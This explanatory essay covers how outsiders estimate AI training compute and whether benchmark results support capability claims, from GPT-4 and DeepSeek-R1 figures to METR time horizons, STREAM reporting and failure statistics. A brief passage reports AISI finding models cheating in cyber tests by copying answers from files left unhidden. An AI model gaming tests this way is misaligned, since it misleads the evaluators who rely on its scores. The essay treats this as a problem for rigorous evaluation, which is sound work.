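Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, data or hardware, so Epoch AI estimated the hardware and the length of training from secondhand reports. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, those chips would have performed between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵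 is within this range.

If the leak is accurate, Epoch AI's figure is probably correct to within a factor of two. The label allows a much wider range because outsiders cannot be sure of the hardware or the training duration. Taken literally, it puts GPT-4's training compute between about 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower end is about what Meta used for the smallest Llama 3 model, which is implausibly low for GPT-4. The label is better understood as a broad grade for the quality of the evidence than as an interval calculated for GPT-4.

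In its 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI grades compute estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. It puts GPT-4 in the low-precision group and reserves "speculative" for models with even less evidence, such as o1. Readers who see "speculative" beside an Epoch AI figure therefore need to check which set of labels applies.

### A later disclosure that tested an estimate

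Estimating compute has become harder as developers have published less and done more training after pretraining. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.

The number of tokens used in reinforcement learning (RL) depends on how many questions the developer sets, how many answers the model attempts for each, and how long the answers are. Developers seldom disclose any of these. Utilisation is also lower and less certain in RL than in pretraining, because chips are less efficient at generating answers than at training on existing text. In their study of R&D spending, Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for RL. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1 to 10 percent.

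DeepSeek-R1 provides a rare test of a compute estimate for reinforcement learning (RL). In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute for R1's main RL stage from DeepSeek's papers. Graphs in the papers showed about 8,000 training steps and an average answer length of about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek had not stated how many questions it used per step or how many answers the model wrote to each, so Epoch AI took those numbers, 1,024 and 64, from an earlier DeepSeek paper. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 2 trillion tokens.

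Epoch AI then multiplied the number of tokens by R1's 37 billion active parameters and by 8 operations per parameter, instead of the usual 6, because R1's attention takes unusually many operations when the model writes long answers. The result was about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $1 million of chip time. Epoch AI named the number of questions per step as its largest source of uncertainty, since using 512 instead of 1,024 would halve the estimate. After allowing for this uncertainty and for R1's second RL stage, Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for everything after V3, and thought it about equally likely to be too high or too low.

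In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training R1 cost $294,000. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025), this was DeepSeek's first released estimate of R1's training costs. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that the company used 512 H800 chips and that the figure excludes the cost of the V3 base model. Epoch AI's figure was 3.4 times too high.

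The estimated number of operations was probably too high as well. If DeepSeek priced a chip-hour at $2, as it did for V3, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours. To perform 6 × 10²³ operations in that time, the chips would have needed to run at about 77 percent of their peak 8-bit rate, compared with 23 percent in V3's pretraining.

Epoch AI had checked its $1 million estimate by pricing the 2 trillion tokens at what DeepSeek charged its customers, which gave between $600,000 and $2.2 million. The agreement between the two estimates was not good evidence that they were right, because both used the same token count, which was their weakest input. An error in the number of questions per step would have affected them equally.

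The error had little effect on the estimated total cost of training R1. Including V3's $5.6 million, the total is $6.6 million with Epoch AI's estimate and $5.9 million with DeepSeek's, a difference of about 12 percent. An equally large error would matter far more for a model whose developer used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

### GPT-5 and the uncertain share of reinforcement learning

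OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI reportedly gives a median estimate of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the total probably below 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning (RL) reportedly used between 10 and 200 percent as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5's training contains neither the median nor the RL range, but it confirms that the group thinks GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 and explains why.

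The reported numbers fit together. The total equals pretraining compute multiplied by one plus the RL share. A share in the middle of the range, measured in ratios, is about 45 percent. With that share, a total of 5 × 10²⁵ implies about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining. Keeping pretraining at that level and changing only the RL share gives:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
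| 10% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 200% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

Changing the RL share alone changes the total by a factor of 2.7 and can bring it up to 10²⁶. Most of the increase comes from the top of the range. Raising the share from 10 to 20 percent adds only 9 percent to the total, while raising it from 100 to 200 percent adds 50 percent. Pretraining compute is also uncertain because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's active parameter count or token count. Outsiders have to infer the model's size from indirect evidence, such as how many obscure facts it can recall. Any error in the pretraining figure changes every total in the table by the same factor.

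The range for RL compute is wide partly because developers were increasing it so quickly. Post-training compute used to be about 1 percent of pretraining compute, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate it would reach 10 percent in four months and 200 percent in a little over nine. An outsider who is unsure by five months how far along OpenAI was when it trained GPT-5 couldn't narrow the range.

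Outsiders have no agreed compute figure for GPT-4.5, which makes it less useful to know that GPT-5 took less. Epoch AI's 2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, apparently based on test scores. However, its article on GPT-5 uses a pretraining cost of around $200 million for GPT-4.5 as a rough illustration. At 40 percent utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI describes as the general industry price, that would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two figures fall on opposite sides of 10²⁶ FLOP.

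### Estimates for 2026 models

Few public estimates exist for the training compute of the leading 2026 models, and those few rest on weak evidence. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that discloses nothing could have trained a larger model. Even xAI's compute is disputed. Transformer reported in 2025 that some people thought the company might have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while others put it closer to 10²⁶.

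The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that training Anthropic's Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. Greenblatt based this on Anthropic's overall compute supply, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's capabilities. Its author looked for reliable compute estimates for recent models and found none.

A company's total chip supply limits how large a training run can be, but an outsider must still guess how many of those chips the company used for one model, for how long, and with which number format. At 40 percent utilisation, 200,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations with 16-bit numbers or 1.2 × 10²⁷ with 8-bit numbers.

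Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and did not expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027. If Greenblatt is right about Mythos and most of its compute went into pretraining, that forecast was too cautious. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP does not rule this out, because Mythos could be an exception.

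### Why estimates from test scores can be circular

Researchers studying how closely training compute predicts benchmark performance cannot use compute figures inferred from benchmark scores. Those figures come from a curve that already relates compute to scores, so plotting them against the same scores will largely reproduce the curve. Including them would make the relationship look stronger than it is. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from such studies, and its database records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter them out.

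The same problem affects comparisons of efficiency. If two companies' models have identical test scores but one company used half as much compute, the test-score method would assign the same compute to both models and hide the difference in efficiency. Epoch AI's estimates for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from test scores, so they cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's belief that it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

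Estimates that rely on trends have a similar weakness. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly what Epoch AI's long-term trend would predict for Mythos. This match makes Greenblatt's figure somewhat more plausible, but anyone who accepts the figure for that reason cannot then cite Mythos as evidence that the trend has continued.

Performance can also influence an estimate that starts from a developer's own statement. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute. Forty percent of Epoch AI's uncertain estimate for GPT-4 is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10²⁵, the amount Inflection had reported for its previous model, because the new model performed better. It is reasonable to assume that the better model used at least as much compute, but a more efficient training method could also explain the improvement.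 The adjustment moved the estimate from below the European threshold to exactly on it.

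## When a test result supports a capability claim

Unlike training compute, many capabilities have no true value that the developer could look up. A developer who claims that a model "reasons at graduate level" has to argue for it from test results, and the argument can fail even if every score is accurate.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to ask what exactly someone is claiming, what that person actually tested, and whether the test supports the claim. They apply these questions to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65 percent of them correctly. People have used high scores on GPQA to support claims of very different breadth:

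- The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences. GPQA mostly supports this claim.
- The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions.
- The model can reason at graduate level in general. GPQA gives this claim very little support.

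A test can measure some abilities directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. Other abilities, such as intelligence, are abstract, so a tester has to explain why the score is evidence of them. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the claim drawn from it, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | What to ask | Example |
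|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | GPQA has no medical questions, so it covers only part of "specialised science". |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with an accepted standard? | GPQA would be better evidence of graduate-level knowledge if models' scores matched their marks in real graduate exams. |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability? | A model that has memorised the answers to a mathematics test can score well and still fail on new problems. |
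| External | Do the results carry over to other settings? | A model that repairs short, tidy programs may struggle with a company's entire codebase. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the result? | A hospital may adopt a model for its high average score, although the model makes more mistakes about some groups of patients. |

The framework does not specify how much evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of GPQA subjective. Evidence can also come from sources other than benchmarks. For example, Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence of its models' mathematical ability than a multiple-choice score.

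### Contaminated data and faulty grading

Developers collect training text from the internet, which includes the questions and answers of many benchmarks. A test is contaminated for a model if the test's answers were in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization.

SWE-bench Verified was for years a standard test of coding ability. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the project's code, and the change counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. Since the projects are public, so are the fixes that human programmers wrote. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

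OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. Those make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score as little as 84 percent. The leading models already scored about 80 percent. Above that level, a model could gain points by remembering details of the original fixes that the faulty tests required, so a rise from 80 to 90 percent could reflect contamination as much as skill.

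Contamination makes scores too high and overly strict grading makes them too low, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Testers can reduce contamination by writing new problems or keeping the problems private, but private problems are harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

### Which version, and how many attempts

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI assembled. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested the released model itself, and it scored about 10 percent.

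Both results can be right, because OpenAI tested an earlier version of o3 with a lot of computation for each problem, and Epoch AI used a newer edition of FrontierMath with more problems. OpenAI's result supported the claim that some version of o3, with enough computation, could solve a quarter of the problems in OpenAI's test. Customers who expected the same from the product were relying on an untested claim. OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath and had access to a large share of its problems, which gave outsiders another reason to want an independent test.

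Meta's Llama 4 is a clearer case of a mismatch between the tested and the released model. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The rating put it in second place. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and mentioned this in its announcement. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Academic studies can have the opposite mismatch when they test models that developers have already replaced.

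The number of attempts matters as much as the version. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten. The 97 percent figure is a fair description only if the user has a way to identify the correct attempt. A computer can check a formal proof, so a user gets the benefit of all ten attempts. Someone who asks a medical question ten times and gets several different answers may have no way of knowing which one is right.

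A developer can also try many models and publish the best result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. That research counted 27 unreleased Meta variants on LMArena in the months before Llama 4. Choosing the best of 27 inflates a score even without any tuning. If all the variants are equally good and chance typically moves each one's score by two points, the highest score will be about four points too high on average.

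Selective reporting can make a model look weaker, too. McCaslin and colleagues describe developers who publish the results of dangerous-capability tests only for models with safeguards switched on. A model that refuses to answer questions about weapons will score low, but that score is poor evidence of what the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards.

### Error bars on a score

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that a tester could have asked, so a score would change somewhat with a different sample. A 95% interval is a range that should contain the model's true success rate in 95 out of 100 cases if the method is sound. For a model that succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent questions, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

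(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right, or 98 percent. The 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 90 percent to nearly 100 percent. A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give 94 to 102 percent, but a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent. The result is strong evidence that the model can do most calculations of this kind, but 50 calculations are too few to tell whether it fails one time in 12 or one time in 200.

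Scores nearer 50 percent are less certain. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated robot and succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which gives an interval of about 51 to 70 percent. If another model had succeeded in 50 episodes, the interval for the 11-point difference would run from 3 points in that model's favour to 25 points in Astra's. A headline that called Astra the better robot controller would then go beyond the evidence.

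Even that interval is probably too narrow for a claim about household or factory tasks in general. The 100 episodes came from only ten tasks, and a model that can open a door once can probably do it again. In the extreme case, where a model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, 100 episodes would provide no more information about new tasks than ten would, and six successes out of ten give an interval of 31 to 83 percent.

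Larger benchmarks give narrower confidence intervals, but a tester needs four times as many questions to halve the interval. A score of 80 percent on GPQA's 448 questions has an interval of about 76 to 83 percent, so Chan's advice to ignore differences of less than one percentage point is lenient for a test of this size.

Formulas of this kind don't account for faulty questions, contamination, or a mismatch between the tested and the released model. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the answers were right and the human solutions contained errors. If three such answers had stayed marked wrong, the score would have been 46 out of 50, with an interval of 81 to 97 percent, and readers could not have told from the interval that the answer key was at fault.

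### METR's task lengths

The evaluator METR publishes probably the best-known measure of AI progress, which expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Critics have long disputed what it shows about real work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time people needed. The time at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's 50% time horizon, which was about 110 minutes for o3.

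METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports 50% and 80% time horizons based on more than a hundred software tasks. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

Recent time horizon estimates have very wide error bars. In early 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures to estimate its upper limit from. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

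The choice of statistical method adds further uncertainty:

- In March 2026 METR (2026) described its correction of a modelling mistake, which had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times. When people failed a task, METR left their attempts out of the average. Taking those failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.
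- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

ErnestScribbler's results support claims about the pace of improvement more strongly than claims about any one model's horizon. But Fithian's analysis gives reason for caution about the pace too, because equal distances on METR's chart do not always represent equal gains in ability.

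None of this settles whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they don't, largely because of differences that METR itself had listed. A computer can score every task, the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and few penalise mistakes or limit resources. METR had also rated how messy its tasks were. Witkin notes that no model tested at the time succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its main result. Those models are now far behind the frontier, so the 30 percent figure is out of date, but the argument about realism doesn't depend on it.

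METR has warned against applying its time horizons outside software. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models process images poorly. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software.

### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Until autumn 2026, critics had little data on how often AI succeeds at the tasks people actually give it. OpenAI and Google then published such data from their own staff. In November, the writer Ramez Naam used the figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that METR-style charts badly overstate what AI can do.

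Naam estimated the 80% horizon, the length of the longest tasks that AI agents complete with 80% success, at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an increase to allow for unclear or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Naam compared these horizons with predictions based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. Among models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles about every five ECI points, so an ECI score can be used to predict a horizon. The predictions were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which implies horizons of roughly nine and six hours.

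Those predictions are extrapolations, not METR measurements. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure, although the comparison is between one company's model and another company's workplace.

The two sides also measure human time differently. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the field and the code may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this but replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. If a factor of ten applies, the gap with OpenAI shrinks from 33-fold to about 3-fold, and the gap with Google to about 4-fold. With a factor of three, the gaps would still be 11-fold and 14-fold. Nobody has measured the actual factor for the tasks at OpenAI and Google.

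It also depends on the choice of 80 percent. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours they went from 13 to 35 percent. A METR-style curve through each month's two figures, taking the middle of each range on a ratio scale, gives these rough lengths:

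| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80 percent row is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than those in the data, so the exact minutes are unreliable. The pattern still helps explain the disagreement. Naam also argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecast, and found that OpenAI's 80 percent length grew slowly between June and October, which matches the rough figures above. But at 50 percent, the length doubled about every five months. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing quite often at short ones.

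The task lengths in OpenAI's data are estimates, and the company warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Success rates will understate the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder or vaguer tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid the tasks that agents usually fail.

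The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69 percent for communication tasks and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. An average over these tasks would change with the mix of tasks, even if the agents stayed the same.

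METR published new results on the same day as Naam's article. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that these skills are becoming more difficult to measure. They had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgment than on coding.

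In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, but METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Both findings can hold only if the bar is lower than actual usefulness. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on tasks of this kind will remain hard to establish.

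These results support part of Naam's case. A model's horizon on tasks that a computer can score is a poor guide to how long a task a researcher can safely hand over, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original set. The results are not evidence that METR's measurements are wrong. METR claims that models succeed at certain software tasks at certain rates. People overclaim when they read its chart as a forecast of how soon AI will replace researchers.

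### What a model report should contain

Most of the problems above are easier to spot when the developer describes the test in detail. AI companies usually publish a report, called a model card or system card, with each major model, but these reports have no common format. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a reporting standard, with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that could help someone build a weapon, though much of it would apply to any capability test.

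STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A developer should state:

- what danger the test is relevant to, and which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability, with a sample question;
- how many questions there are, what form they take, who or what grades the answers, and how reliable the grading is;
- the exact version of the model, any safeguards that were active, and how the testers tried to get its best performance;
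- average or maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions;
- how people performed on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense;
- what the developer concludes, what evidence would change its mind, and whether anyone involved disagreed.

A model report earns one point, half a point or none for each criterion. Only information in the report counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear in someone else's paper about the benchmark.

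The requirement to say in advance what a score will mean is especially useful because it stops developers from adjusting their reasoning afterwards to suit the result. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science graduates without special training score 60 percent. Since the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60 almost certainly lacks expert ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it.

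McCaslin and colleagues applied the criteria to several existing model reports and describe many gaps in current practice. Developers often leave out basic details of their methods. Some describe a model as better than the average human without explaining which humans they mean, and others give no human comparison. When a model scores badly, readers often cannot tell whether it lacks the ability, the testers made too little effort, or the safeguards interfered. Developers may also alter a published benchmark. When OpenAI tested o3, it turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers unaware of the change would compare the score with results from an easier test.

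If OpenAI had followed STREAM's rules on model versions and testing conditions when it announced o3's FrontierMath score, readers would have known that the 25 percent might not apply to the eventual product. STREAM would have done less to expose the problems with SWE-bench Verified. Its checklist covers quality control of the grading but has no separate item on contaminated data. The standard also measures only how well a developer describes a test, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a bad test well.

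Staufer and colleagues (2025) proposed "audit cards", on which evaluators would record the computing resources and data they had available, and whether anyone independent had reviewed their work. These details matter most when evaluators report that they found no dangerous capability. That finding is much weaker evidence after three days of testing through a public chat window than after two months with full access to the model.

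Developers can object that reporting at this level takes a lot of work. They usually write their reports under pressure to release a model, and most of STREAM's criteria apply to each test separately. Because some criteria are alternatives to others, a typical test needs about 18 answers, so a report on ten tests would need about 180, plus five about the overall conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria, and they provide a template. They also designed STREAM so that it should not add much work to a rigorous evaluation. This is a good answer for developers that ran their tests carefully, since they already have the information. A developer that never checked its graders or recorded its settings would have more to do, but proper testing would require most of that work anyway.

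The more serious objection is that details of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. A sample question might name a dangerous pathogen or reveal which step of a process is hardest. STREAM allows developers to black out such details as long as readers can still judge how difficult the question is. If even the redacted question would reveal too much, a developer can give the information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to rely on that body's judgment of unpublished evidence. The objection applies to only a small part of what STREAM requires, since the number of questions, the model version and the size of the error bars would seldom help anyone make a weapon.

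## Claims that AI cannot do something

Failures show only that a model did not solve a problem under the conditions tried. To show that the model cannot solve it, a tester would have to rule out every prompt, tool, time limit and number of attempts that might have produced a success, whereas one verified success is enough to show that it can.

The success still needs checking. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capabilities. A model that copies the answer from a file the tester forgot to hide has not shown that it can break into a computer. A model can also succeed by luck. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs.

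The asymmetry applies to specific tasks. The claim that AI can do an accountant's job covers thousands of tasks, so one success is little evidence for it.

### The rule of three

Failures are still evidence, and it is possible to calculate how much. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

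(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise when their answers are unreliable, gives exact bounds for 8 to 64 attempts, and the same formula gives the bound for 100.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
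| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

After 100 failures in 100 attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%. The true rate may be zero or close to 3%, and at 3% a million attempts would produce about 30,000 successes. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

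A 3 percent success rate is useless to a customer who needs reliable bookkeeping, but it may be enough for someone trying to break into a computer network, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

### When attempts are not independent

The rule of three fails when attempts share a cause. If a bug in the tester's software cuts off the end of the instructions, the model may fail 100 times for the same reason, and those failures give little more evidence than one would. The rule also fails if the model's chance of success improves later, for instance because an agent keeps notes on what went wrong.

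Testers sometimes divide a long, dangerous task into milestones and start the agent at each one, because complete successes are too rare to measure. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, on a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used these 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. The answer is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

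The difference is so large because 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8 percent at each milestone. An agent with that rate would rarely pass four milestones in a row, but if it kept its progress, it would finish after about 45 attempts on average.

Even these limits hold only if an agent's chance of success never rises above its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show what can go wrong if it does. Suppose a hidden factor is present in 3 percent of cases, and every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. A tester who measures two milestones separately will find a 3 percent success rate at each and may multiply them to estimate a 0.09 percent chance of passing both. The agent will pass both 3 percent of the time, about 33 times as often as estimated.

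### How weak elicitation lowers results

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model achieves in a test and what it could achieve with more effort from the tester. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common ways to narrow it, such as prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. A tester who skips these methods may conclude that a model cannot do a task when it failed only because of a poor setup.

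AI systems sometimes fail tasks for reasons unrelated to ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 agent transcripts in which staff found refusals and tool-use faults.

Testers also limit how many tokens an agent may use. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

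How much a larger budget helps depends on the task and on how generous the usual limit already is. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks, with these average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
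| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Software scores gained little when AISI raised budgets above the usual limits, but they rose by about 25 percent when it raised the budget tenfold from 1 million tokens. HealthBench scores barely rose even when the budget was hundreds of times larger, so a low score there is harder to blame on the token limit. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) similarly says that a raw score is fine if further spending would hardly change it, but that otherwise the metric has to take spending into account.

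Low token limits can hide progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For one recent model, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher limit.

But generous testing can exaggerate how well a model will perform for users. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and gave credit if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they did not. These results are good evidence against a claim that a model cannot solve a problem, but weaker evidence that it will solve the problem for a user.

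### What a tester must do before a failure counts

In guidelines for testing agents, METR (2024) distinguishes failures that reflect a real limitation from "spurious" ones that a tester could easily fix. Refusals, software bugs and giving up with most of the budget unused are spurious. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a real limitation. Other failures involve trade-offs, because a fix for one task may cause trouble on others. For example, an agent made to check its work very carefully may run out of tokens.

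METR recommends roughly the following procedure:

1. Give the model the best available tools and surrounding software, with at least basic training in following instructions and using tools.
2. Practise on a separate set of tasks, and fix the main causes of failure there.
3. Run the real test and read the record of every run that fell short of the best possible score.
4. Where a failure is spurious, fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
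5. Explain each remaining failure, and declare that no easy way to improve the results dramatically is known.

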